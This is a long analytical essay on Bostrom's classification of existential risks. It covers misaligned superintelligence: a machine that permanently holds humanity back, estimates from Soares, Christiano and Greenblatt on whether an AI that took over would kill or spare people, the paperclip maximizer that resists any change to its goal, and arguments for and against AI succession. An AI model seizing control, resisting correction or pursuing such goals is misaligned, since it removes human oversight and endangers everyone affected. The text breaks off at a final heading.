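In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a power that dominated Earth's civilization would still face competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so the debate isn't about control that lasts "forever". On a strict reading of "permanently", the flawed superintelligence might therefore not count as an existential risk at all. This limit would hardly matter to anyone living under the superintelligence, and *AGI and Lock-in* already makes an exception for outside interference.

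### Who decides what is desirable

Even if a superintelligence takes over and its rule lasts, calling the result a shriek requires a judgement about what would have been desirable. Bostrom admits this but doesn't supply that judgement. Bloom and colleagues call the category "mainly undefined" for this reason.

Some critics think the paper does contain an answer, but the wrong one. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's early papers. They say it rests on transhumanism, on the view that we should create as much well-being as possible in the universe, and on the view that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. Together, these beliefs make a future with vast numbers of enhanced beings the standard, and any lasting failure to reach it a catastrophe.

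Cremer and Kemp's most telling example is a world in which people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. Under the techno-utopian definitions, this is an existential catastrophe, as is extinction in a nuclear war. They make the point using technological maturity, a standard Bostrom adopted later, but such a world would also count as an existential catastrophe in his 2002 scheme, as a crunch.

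Cremer and Kemp also present evidence that few people share this standard, although the evidence is thin. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views to which utilitarianism belongs. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association received 760 responses, 90% of them from men, and the median age was in the early thirties. That survey covered people who had joined a transhumanist organisation, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many other people would accept some or all of transhumanism if asked.

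The literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods make a similar criticism in *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*. They object that existential risk research turns glorious posthuman futures from a possibility into an obligation. They write that "To just be okay is not okay", because Bostrom classes staying human forever as a disaster even though the goal of maxipok is only an "okay outcome".

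They also quote the definition of a shriek as if Bostrom were warning against deciding not to pursue utopia. This misreads him, because in a shriek posthumanity has already arrived. People who decline posthumanity altogether would be in a crunch, and the objection is strongest in that case.

Schuster and Woods also object to Bostrom's placing genocide in the local row of his grid, below the existential risks. They argue that those who commit genocide want to remake the human condition permanently, by removing some ways of being human and installing a new one, and that this already fits his definition of an existential risk. Bostrom would presumably answer that past regimes of this kind fell and that humanity as a whole kept its potential. But a regime with the same aims and a superintelligence to enforce them would be a clear example of the shriek described in section 6.3, and readers could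 see what is wrong with it even if they don't admire posthumanity.

This is essentially Bostrom's own defence, that some scenarios would be shrieks under "most reasonable interpretations". Cremer and Kemp concede that there are futures almost no one would want to live in, and suggest in a footnote that it may be easier to specify dystopias that most theories of value reject than to agree on humanity's potential. But they insist that we have to say what is morally valuable before we can identify a dystopia, and that agreement soon declines when we consider outcomes other than extinction.

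A future can count as a shriek even by the critics' own values. Cremer and Kemp complain that techno-utopian futures offer pleasurable and often virtual experiences in which purpose, virtue, love and justice play no central role. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might be delighted if a superintelligence imposed such a world on everyone. For people who care about purpose and justice, it would be a posthuman world with most of the good left out, which is close to Bostrom's definition. The idea of a badly narrowed future therefore doesn't depend on transhumanism, even though Bostrom's wording does.

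How well the defence supports section 6.2 depends on the version of the scenario. People with almost any moral view would condemn Moore's version, in which humanity is miserable under a machine that nobody can remove. They would disagree more about a version in which the machine has misread our values but everyone is healthy, clever and content. Some would object that nobody chose this life or can change it, others that it contains too little, and some would see no disaster.

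## A machine that keeps humanity alive but holds it back

A superintelligence with faulty goals might stop people from developing further without killing them or running their lives. Bostrom covers this case in two sentences, in footnote 11 of the 2002 paper. He imagines a badly programmed superintelligence that "decided to hold humanity back indefinitely", and he doubts that this could count as a whimper. For the case to be a whimper, the machine would have to be so limited that it "wouldn't itself count as some form of posthumanity". Otherwise, the case would be a shriek.

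### A probable slip in footnote 11

Judging from the rest of the paper, "whimper" is probably a mistake for "crunch". Bostrom attached the footnote to "Something unforeseen", the last entry in his list of crunches, and he doesn't reach the whimpers until two sections later. A humanity that survives but can never develop further also matches his definition of a crunch almost word for word.

The condition in the second sentence makes no sense for a whimper, which begins with a posthuman civilization that later decays. If the machine isn't posthuman and keeps people from becoming posthuman, there is no such civilization, so the condition meant to make the case a whimper would prevent it from being one. Both sentences fit the definitions if "whimper" is replaced with "crunch".

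There is some evidence that "whimper" was intended. The current copy on Bostrom's website keeps the word, although other errors have been corrected. The journal version gives the Hiroshima bomb's yield as 2 kilotons and lists "draughts" among the dangers people have lived through, while the current copy has about 16 kilotons and "droughts". Whoever made these changes either thought "whimper" was right or overlooked it, which would be easy to do because the sentence reads smoothly with either word. The title of Bostrom's 2001 talk put whimpers second, where crunches are now, so the word may be left over from an earlier order, but that is only a guess.

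### When the machine counts as posthumanity

On this reading of the footnote, the case can be a crunch if the machine is not a form of posthumanity, because then nobody has reached that stage. If it is one, posthumanity has been reached without us, and the case is a shriek.

The test is hard to apply because Bostrom defines posthumanity as a society of enhanced beings "that we might one day be able to become". A single machine isn't a society, and people don't become a machine by building one. He must have been using the term more loosely here, to include successors that people make. The word "limited" is also puzzling when applied to a superintelligence. If its intellect isn't limited, the limit presumably lies in its goals or actions, but Bostrom doesn't specify.

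Suppose the makers of a superintelligence want it to prevent dangerous inventions but word the prohibition too broadly. The machine shuts down every laboratory that works on AI, uploading or genetic enhancement, and builds nothing for itself beyond what this job requires. People otherwise live as they please, with roughly today's technology and lifespans. This is a crunch with the same outcome as Bostrom's fundamentalist world government, except that a machine enforces the ban instead of the police.

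Even this case isn't clearly a crunch. To enforce the ban for thousands of years, the machine would have to find secret research, repair itself and outwit people who study its weaknesses. The better it does this, the odder it is to call it limited. Someone who judges posthumanity by capacities, as Bostrom's definition does, could classify even this machine as posthuman and the case as a shriek, while someone who looks at what the machine has built would still call it a crunch.

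Now suppose that the machine has wider ambitions. It mines the asteroids, does its own science, copies itself into millions of cooperating minds and spreads to other stars, while people live on a reserve on Earth. This is much more like a society of highly enhanced beings, so by Bostrom's test the case is a shriek, provided that the machine's civilization contains very little of what is desirable. (The same question comes up if the machine has killed everyone and there is no reserve.)

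The definition of a crunch fits the reserve too, since human life continues and humankind has permanently lost its chance of becoming posthuman. The footnote in effect makes the case a shriek if anything counts as posthumanity, even if no human being has a part in it. People on the reserve might not know whether they were in a crunch or a shriek, because their towns, medicine and lifespans could be exactly the same in both. The difference lies in what the machine does elsewhere.

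### Whether a machine in control would spare people

Both versions assume that the machine lets people live. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thinks that a machine with no interest in people would kill them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points out that the biosphere is full of usable energy. He estimates from memory that burning a square metre of it would yield about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls on that area in a day. The Sun offers far more, but a machine that enclosed it to collect its light would freeze the Earth. The machine would also get more energy from using both the Sun and the biosphere than from using the Sun alone.

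Soares's other argument applies directly to footnote 11. People who have built one superintelligence might build another that could seriously rival the first. The first could prevent this by watching everyone indefinitely, as Bostrom's restraining machine would have to do. Soares thinks killing people would be much easier than monitoring opponents trying to evade detection. He thinks humanity is unlikely to end up confined to the solar system and "shackled forever to a low tech level".

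One commenter replied that guarding people would take few resources. Several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with human bodies, and the total would be nowhere near a trillionth of the machine's resources. This is a good answer to the claim that monitoring is too hard, but it also weakens the case for a crunch. A machine with guards that good could let people have a great deal of technology, as long as they didn't build a rival. The commenter expects people to get a small share of the resources, and thinks the machine could avoid confining them or keeping their technology low while giving up little.

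The main argument against Soares is that a machine would give up very little by sparing people. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated in the same discussion that killing everyone would gain a machine between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The main drawback of keeping people alive would be delay, because the fastest possible industrial growth would wreck the climate they depend on. He guessed the delay would be about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano sees many ways a machine might come to care slightly about the civilization that made it.

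Ryan Greenblatt develops the argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He thinks it about 85% likely that a misaligned AI in control would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20% likely that a small motive wouldn't be enough. This gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for machines that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial growth at 15%. He adds 4% for machines that actively want to kill people and about 5% for deaths in the takeover itself, which brings the total to around 25%. If extinction doesn't happen, he expects about 35% of people to die. Overall, the expected death toll is about half of the people now alive.

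A machine with no affection for humans might still keep them alive because it expects to meet aliens who would pay for that, or it might store people's brain states and sell them later, which Soares grants is plausible. Greenblatt also includes "acausal" trade, in which parties that can never communicate each keep their side of a bargain because they predict that the other will. One reader of the notes puts the combined probability of all these reasons at no more than 10–15%. Most of that comes from trade with aliens, which the reader also doubts, because the aliens would have to care about humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for their loss.

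An example from the same reader helps show a gap in the argument that slight concern for people is enough because sparing them takes few resources. In it, a machine values each star it keeps for itself at 1,000 units and counts each human death as a loss of 1 unit. It would lose 8 billion units by killing eight billion people, so it would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing them, which is far more than the solar system. But if a month's delay meant losing a single galaxy of a hundred billion stars, it would lose 100 trillion units by waiting, so it would kill everyone. The machine compares amounts, so it doesn't matter that a galaxy may be only a billionth of what it can eventually reach. Slight concern is enough only if extra galaxies become worth less to the machine as it acquires more of them, or if it cares about people in proportion to everything it has.

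Greenblatt lists other ways a weak motive to keep humanity alive could fail. The machine might be so impatient that even a month's delay matters to it. It might never get round to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations. Several machines might be in an industrial race in which none could slow down without falling behind. Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, because a lead of a few days can decide a war even when it adds almost nothing to the total resources available. He puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50% than to 99%.

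These figures are guesses. In the discussion under Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later reduced it to about 20%. His definitions also changed. His earlier figures left out cases in which the machine lets everyone live a normal lifespan but doesn't let human civilization continue after that. In his later notes, he counts as extinction any takeover that leads to the death of every human within 300 years, which would include such cases. This kind of slow extinction has no clear place in the 2002 scheme.

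Soares also said that his argument covers only a completely indifferent machine. He doesn't confidently rule out "a small future" for humanity on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. The remaining disagreement is about whether the machine would care at all, and he thinks making it care even a little is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Most of the survivors imagined in this dispute would live on a reserve, which counts as a shriek in Bostrom's classification. Greenblatt and Christiano both imagine a machine that takes nearly everything and expands into space, and Greenblatt adds that people might live in a shelter while it boils the oceans. Another commenter expects AI systems to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, which might leave humanity a virtual world in a tiny corner with no prospect of growth. The outcome would be a crunch only if the machine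 did not aim to build a civilization of its own. Greenblatt mentions AIs that "intrinsically dislike change", but he thinks they would alter the odds of survival only a little, because if several AIs had power, at least one would probably aim to expand.

The dispute matters less for judging how bad a takeover would be than for predicting what would happen to the people alive at the time. Greenblatt says that whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90% probably shouldn't change what anyone does about AI, since humanity would lose control of its future either way. A commenter who disagreed with Soares replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the distant galaxies. Such people would care mostly about whether a takeover led to a bang or a reserve.

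### Humans who hold themselves back

People could also stop their own development. A society that permanently gave up technology would be in a crunch, however contented its members were. Bostrom concludes that without technology our chance of avoiding existential risk would be nil, which follows from the definition of a crunch.

A permanent ban on superintelligence would not necessarily be a crunch, because people might still become posthuman through genetic engineering or other methods. It would be a crunch only if it also blocked those methods, or if none of them worked without superintelligence.

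Bostrom thought that bans on commercially valuable technologies would probably fail, so in section 9.4 he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies' dangers. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating robots before the robots themselves.

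Bostrom puts superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. It could advise on policy, and by greatly accelerating nanotechnology it would shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive robots and an adequate defence. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. The main exception, he says, is that nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, which matters if uploading is the safer way to reach superintelligence.

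Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that we will have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what". As an invented example, suppose that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of disaster whenever it comes, and nanotechnology a 10% risk, which falls to 2% if a superintelligence is there to help. The chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.98, or 78.4%, if superintelligence comes first, and 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, if nanotechnology does. But if researchers use the extra time to halve the risk from superintelligence, the chance with nanotechnology first rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and waiting is better. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on how much safer superintelligence becomes with time, which he doesn't discuss in that section.

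In section 9.4, Bostrom recommends pursuing surveillance technology as vigorously as possible because it would help to enforce regulation. This conflicts with his list of crunches, where advanced surveillance is one of the things that could make a fundamentalist world government impossible to overthrow. He acknowledges in a footnote that dictators could misuse surveillance, and favours arrangements in which citizens can watch the agencies that watch them.

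### How long a delay can last

A temporary delay can't be a crunch, since a crunch requires a permanent loss. It could still be a shriek if a desirable future has to include the people who are alive today, as in Bostrom's example of a smooth transition eighty years from now. He doesn't endorse this assumption, which he says is "loaded with a profound axiological problem", a problem about what is ultimately valuable. Someone who gives equal weight to future people would think a safer transition well worth an eighty-year delay.

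In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people now alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it now increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so *x* can be as high as 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much the medicine extends life. If it added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

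That model allows only a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually less than ten years. The longest delays are justified when safety progress is moderately slow, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. If the initial risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after the first capable systems exist, when researchers can test them directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that stage and then pausing, often for some months or a few years, before full deployment.

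The model overstates how many people would die in the first few years of waiting because it gives everyone the same constant risk of death, one in 40 per year. In a population of eight billion, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Real deaths are concentrated in old age, so the best delay would probably be somewhat longer in a more realistic model.

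The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he is well above the world's median age, so, other things being equal, Bostrom's model would favour an earlier launch for him than for most people. A 97% limit would be absurd as a policy for humanity's long-term future. Bostrom notes that, according to his earlier work, even very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delays reduce existential risk. In a note to the paper's forum version, he writes that he had planned to analyse timing from that standpoint too, but set it aside because the paper was already so long.

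A temporary slowdown, then, is not a crunch. A slowdown of a few years also falls far short of Bostrom's condition for a shriek, which requires almost everyone now alive to have died before the transition. At 62 million deaths a year, about 1.5% of them would die during a two-year slowdown. Those deaths would be a serious loss if superintelligence would have prevented them, but they have to be weighed against the risk that the slowdown removes.

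One way a pause could go wrong, according to Bostrom, is that it "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent. He also warns that enforcement could require a strong control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism, which would bring the pause closer to the crunch he described in 2002.

A ban with no end date may not be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom observes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a team of genetically engineered geniuses has helped make the transition safe. Humanity keeps its potential as long as later generations can repeal such a treaty, whereas the machine in footnote 11 would prevent them from changing the rule even if everyone wanted to.

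## A paperclip maker that outlives humanity

The best-known example of a misaligned superintelligence is a machine that makes paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagines well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips. It turns the whole Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom doesn't mention any deaths in this example, but nobody could live on a planet made of factories, and he writes earlier in the paper that the first superintelligence could "kill off all other agents".

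Bostrom cites his 2002 classification in this paper but doesn't place the paperclip maker in it. The machine is harder to classify than it seems, because humanity is gone but an intelligence from Earth keeps expanding.

### From a design mistake to factories in space

Bostrom uses paperclips to show that a machine's goals needn't resemble human ones. A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, or it might have a "completely arbitrary" goal and resist any attempt to change it. Bostrom also infers from this resistance that a machine that starts out friendly won't choose to become unfriendly.

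The machine would get its power from inventions. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing, weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely, and self-replicating interstellar probes, with which it could leave the solar system. He thinks the final step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, so people might have little time to notice the mistake.

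Bostrom also describes a subtler result of the same mistake, a "false utopia" that we might now judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. If its people were posthuman and had lost nearly everything of value, that would be a shriek, but it is less obvious where the paperclip maker belongs in his classification.

### Bang, shriek or neither

The paperclip scenario is most naturally classed as a bang, because everyone dies in a fairly sudden accident. This classification takes "Earth-originating intelligent life" to mean humans and their possible descendants. Much of the 2002 paper supports that reading. Its subtitle is "Analyzing Human Extinction Scenarios", and Bostrom explains his definition by saying that an existential risk imperils "humankind as a whole". He also lists a superintelligence that annihilates humankind as a bang, so he presumably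 didn't think the machine's own survival ruled that out.

Bostrom doesn't explain why he chose the broader phrase, but it avoids a problem with definitions based on the survival of our species. If everyone chose to become an upload or to have genetically enhanced children, until no *Homo sapiens* remained, such a definition would count this as a catastrophe, whereas Bostrom hopes for something of the kind. However, the broader phrase doesn't distinguish between descendants we would welcome and a factory that killed us.

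In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Émile Torres, who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, distinguishes two kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction is the complete and permanent disappearance of our species. Final extinction also requires that we leave no successors, such as genetically modified humanoids or superintelligent AIs. The paperclip maker causes terminal extinction but not final extinction. Neither term quite matches what Bostrom seems to have meant by a "bang", because terminal extinction includes a happy transition to enhanced descendants and final extinction excludes cases where a machine kills us and survives.

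Taken literally, Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" covers the paperclip maker too, since it originated on Earth and is intelligent by definition. Someone could argue that it isn't alive, and then the outcome would still be a bang. But Bostrom counts a world run by an upload as posthuman, and an upload is software, so he can't easily require life to be biological.

If the machine counts as surviving intelligent life, a disaster in which it kills everyone has no clear place in Bostrom's four classes. It isn't a bang, because intelligent life survives. It isn't a crunch, because human life doesn't continue, or a whimper, because no posthuman civilization came first. A shriek requires posthumanity, in the sense of beings that humans might become, and humans don't become the paperclip maker.

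Footnote 11, on the machine that holds humanity back, suggests a way to classify the paperclip maker, since it allows a superintelligence to count as a form of posthumanity. The paperclip maker would then be an extremely narrow form of posthumanity, and the outcome would be a shriek. Bostrom's list of shrieks already includes an upload's world that could be worse than worthless, so a merely worthless future should qualify too, though it might seem odd to call a future with nothing good in it a narrow band of what is desirable.

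The machine that turns the solar system into a calculator raises the same difficulty, because it too outlives the people who built it. It might be easier to classify if it eventually stopped. A calculator that found its proof, fell idle and broke down would leave no intelligent life behind, which would be extinction even on the literal reading. The paperclip maker doesn't finish while there is matter within reach. (A thorough one might end by turning itself into paperclips, but far too late to count as a sudden disaster.)

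Whichever class is right, the paperclip maker can still be an existential disaster, because the definition of existential risk also covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential. If "potential" means the ability to spread and build things, the machine fulfils it better than humans ever have. The machine causes a loss only if "potential" means the possibility of a future worth having, and some people think machines could have such a future without humans.

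### Machines as humanity's children

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Robot* (1999) Bostrom cites in the paperclip paper, regards intelligent machines as our offspring, or "mind children". He expects them to outgrow and displace us, and this doesn't greatly alarm him. Parents want their children to go further than they did, and he thinks we should likewise give the machines every advantage and then bow out. On this view, humanity mainly passes on its knowledge and culture, which a machine can inherit as well as a baby can.

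The paperclip maker would be an odd sort of child. It might know everything we know, but use that knowledge only to make paperclips.

Paul Christiano, who also argued that a machine might spare us, objected in 2018 that it would be just as accurate to compare AI systems with the companies we create. One can imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximizing profit, or whatever goal profit had become by then. Christiano doesn't rule out that this would be valuable in itself, but the fact that we made something doesn't guarantee that its success would be good.

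### How much a successor would need to inherit

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that almost any future will be worthless unless detailed human values shape it. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and purposes he couldn't understand, but he claims that such a galaxy won't come about by itself, because good things appear only when something that values them acts to create them.

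Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all our values but lack one. A mind without our dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that values our feelings, but not the things they are about, might feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery without having done either. A mind that doesn't value experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he admits he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible.

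The argument depends on how the parts of a good life combine. Suppose a future has ten qualities, each scored from 0 to 1, and scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth. It is worth 0.9 if its value is the average of the scores, but nothing if its value is their product. Yudkowsky thinks that several qualities of a good life, though not all, combine by multiplication.

This is plausible for consciousness, since a discovery does no good if nobody experiences it. It is less clear for novelty, because someone who thinks only pleasure matters might see nothing wrong with repeating the same ecstasy endlessly.

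Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent machine would not necessarily come to share our taste for novelty. Curiosity and boredom are useful to a maximizer only as long as it expects to find something better by exploring. After that, it repeats the best option it has found. Our wish for novelty for its own sake comes from our evolution.

In his blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander grants that even a paperclip maximizer would study physics, because physics would help it build better machines. But other things we care about don't follow from every goal, and he is unsure how much art and music would survive. The physics is also only a modest consolation, since the machine would presumably stop studying it once it no longer helped make paperclips.

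A more serious objection is that Yudkowsky's argument may prove too much. People also disagree about what is valuable, and our descendants in a million years may not share our morality. If small differences in values ruin everything, a future shaped by our descendants might be nearly as worthless to us as one shaped by a machine. Yudkowsky could answer that human beings share most of their emotional makeup, so they usually disagree about less essential things. That is reasonable for people like us, but less reassuring for uploads that can edit their own emotions.

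He also replies to people who find his view parochial. Wanting the universe to contain many kinds of mind is itself a human value, and a paperclip maker doesn't have it. So someone who welcomes strange successors for the sake of variety has a reason to make sure those successors value variety too.

### Christiano's test for a good successor

Christiano takes a middle position. He calls an AI aligned if it tries to do what its human operators want, and he asks which unaligned AIs we should still be glad to see running the universe. A good successor, for him, is an AI he would rather give control to than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor's future must be worth at least 0.9.

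His argument that some AIs would pass begins with the golden rule. He would be uncomfortable if the people of Earth exploited the people of another star, and our relation to an unaligned AI might be much the same. He then describes a strategy he admits is implausible, in which we simulate a planet until evolution produces a civilization slightly less advanced than ours, then show it the real world and hand over control. If every civilization did this, they would in effect exchange homes, which seems better than each running a 10% risk of extinction.

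Selfish civilizations could take part in the exchange without giving anything up, so Christiano suggests testing whether the simulated civilization would hand over control in our position. We might be inside such a test ourselves, which would give us a selfish reason to be generous. The argument supports handing the world to a civilization that evolved much as ours did, but it gives little support for handing it to a paperclip maker or to a system that a company has trained to do useful work.

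Christiano tentatively guessed that good outcomes from unaligned AI might recover 25% of the expected value we lose by failing to align it. He said he could revise that figure to zero or above 90% after more thought.

The 25% figure is an expected value, so it doesn't determine how to classify any particular future. Every such future might keep a quarter of the possible value, in which case shrieks would be rare, because a quarter is hardly an "extremely narrow band". The same figure could also come from a one-in-four chance of an excellent future and a three-in-four chance of a worthless one.

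Christiano would still prefer aligned AI to a successor that was probably good. Aligned AI leaves people free to think for longer and hand over power later, while handing power to an unaligned AI may be irreversible. This is perhaps the most persuasive argument against hurrying to replace ourselves, because it doesn't assume that machines are worth less than people.

### Whether anyone would be there

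A machine that felt nothing could be intelligent, and so satisfy the literal wording of the 2002 definition, without its future being good for anyone. Bostrom leaves this possibility open in the paperclip paper, where he mentions the inner conscious life of an artificial intellect "if it has one". (His 2013 classification considers unconscious machines directly, and competition between machines might remove consciousness even from a society that began with it.)

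Nobody can reliably tell whether a machine of this kind would be conscious. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AIs have nothing like them. It isn't clear that minds based on deep learning, the technique behind current systems, would need them to be conscious.

Consciousness wouldn't be enough to make the paperclip maker a good successor. It might feel nothing but the same satisfaction as the number of paperclips grew. It might also build conscious workers and control them through pain, if pain were an efficient signal, which could make its future worse than an empty universe.

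Christiano argues that even if we have a duty not to mistreat a conscious machine, we don't have to approve of whatever it wants to do with the galaxy. We already make this distinction with people, since a tyrant can suffer like anyone else and still shouldn't have power. Christiano also worries that companies will make systems that are very good at seeming human, so that people who doubt their claims look like monsters.

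Alexander would accept successors more readily if they were clearly distinct individuals. He says there are already millions of instances of GPT, but that together they might be more like a hive mind than a nation. Individuality also matters to Bostrom's definition, in which posthumanity is supposed to be a society. In the paperclip paper, Bostrom says that artificial minds could quickly become numerous, but that it might be more efficient to concentrate computing power in a single one.

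Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, thinks the paperclip maker has misled people about the AIs likely to succeed humanity. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he argues that low estimates of these AIs' moral value often rest on this stereotype, or on the assumption that AIs without special training would have alien or random preferences. He supports his claim about what people think with a poll of his Twitter followers, which is weak evidence.

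Barnett's positive case, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, is stronger. He expects unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share human social and moral concepts. He would give them some control over the future, as he would give it to human children who didn't share his exact values. He thinks preferring human values to AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial standpoint.

If Barnett is right, there may be many possible futures between aligned AI and a paperclip maker. But understanding a moral concept is different from caring about it, as the earlier dispute about machines that know what we meant showed. A system could learn everything people have written about kindness and use it only to predict their behavior.

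Barnett also accepts that the value of alignment depends on one's goal. He thinks making AIs share human preferences may be neither good nor bad on balance for someone who wants to maximize total long-term welfare, but is much more clearly good for someone who wants to preserve the human species or help the people alive now.

### Defenders and critics of AI succession

By 2025, supporters of replacement were holding their own events. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Its organizer, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants people to build a "worthy successor". Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

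Faggella argues that consciousness, which makes experience and moral value possible, may be the rarest and most valuable thing in the universe. Humanity carries it now, but AI might take it further and have experiences better than any we can imagine. If so, he asks why we should stand in the way. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, similarly says in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

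This is a serious argument if its conditions hold. Most of us wouldn't value intelligent aliens less for not being human, and it is hard to explain why a machine with an equally rich life should count for less. But even by Faggella's standard, an unconscious paperclip maker would be a catastrophe, because no conscious life would succeed us.

Some of his allies require less of a successor to humanity. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, describes it as faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Intelligence alone wouldn't rule out the paperclip maker, which is more intelligent than any human. One AI company researcher told Samuel that he would accept human extinction because AI systems learn from human text, so the human spirit would live on in them. But a paperclip maker could also have learned from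 human text.

Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to judge humanity from the standpoint of the universe. But it doesn't show that a world of machines would be worthless, since conscious machines would be someone too. Samuel also concedes that we can't expect our descendants to look the same in a million years, and she rejects the kind of humanism in which only people as they are today have value.

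*Why I am not a successionist* defends a preference for a future in which our actual descendants settle other planets, even if they do so more slowly and produce less total welfare than AI would. This loyalty is much like a parent's attachment to a child, which doesn't end when someone offers a cleverer and happier child in exchange. The essay does allow that trying to build a worthy successor makes sense if human extinction is nearly inevitable.

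Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told Jacobin that people who think like Sutton are "playing dice with humanity's future" and that the law should forbid it. His objection has force even if worthy successors are possible, because the people who would bear the risk haven't agreed to it, and most of them would lose everything if the machine turned out badly.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that people can relieve the tension by coming to see humanity's replacement by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. He is probably right about some people, but his explanation doesn't show whether their belief is true. One could explain the opposite belief in a similar way, as a comfort to people who would like to matter forever.

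It is unclear how many people want succession. Samuel says the view isn't fringe, while the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks few people hold it but that they have great influence. Critics sometimes count people whose views are uncertain as supporters. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes how the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Someone who hopes that people will become posthuman might also hesitate, without wanting a machine to replace them.

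### The same deaths in different classes

The dispute affects the classification because the fate of today's people doesn't settle the class. Suppose that a superintelligence kills everyone within a week. Four possible aftermaths would have the same death toll:

| What remains | If only humans and the beings they become count | If a machine successor can count as posthumanity |
| --- | --- | --- |
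| Nothing intelligent | Bang | Bang |
| An unconscious paperclip maker | Bang | Shriek |
| A machine civilization full of suffering | Bang | Shriek, perhaps worse than extinction |
| A machine civilization with lives as good as any we could have had | Bang | No existential disaster |

Classifying the last three cases in the right-hand column requires judging what the successor's existence is worth. Choosing the middle column implies that no machine could take our place, however good its life, so it doesn't avoid that judgement. Someone might defend that choice out of loyalty to humanity, as *Why I am not a successionist* does, but the number of deaths can't justify it.

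Bostrom relies on a value judgement even in the simplest case, where nothing survives. One hazard he considers too unlikely for his list of bangs is that humanity becomes "illuminated" and stops reproducing or commits collective suicide. He writes that this wouldn't be an existential disaster if it really were better not to exist. He therefore defines a bang on the assumption that being alive is no worse than not existing. By similar reasoning, he might have to say that the death of humanity wouldn't be an existential disaster if something at least as good replaced it.

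That would have an uncomfortable consequence for Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of an okay outcome, because the last case in the table would count as okay even though it began with the killing of eight billion people. Since Maxipok is only a first guide, the prohibition on murder would have to rule out that case, which the classification can't do.

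## Many competing machines and no single takeover

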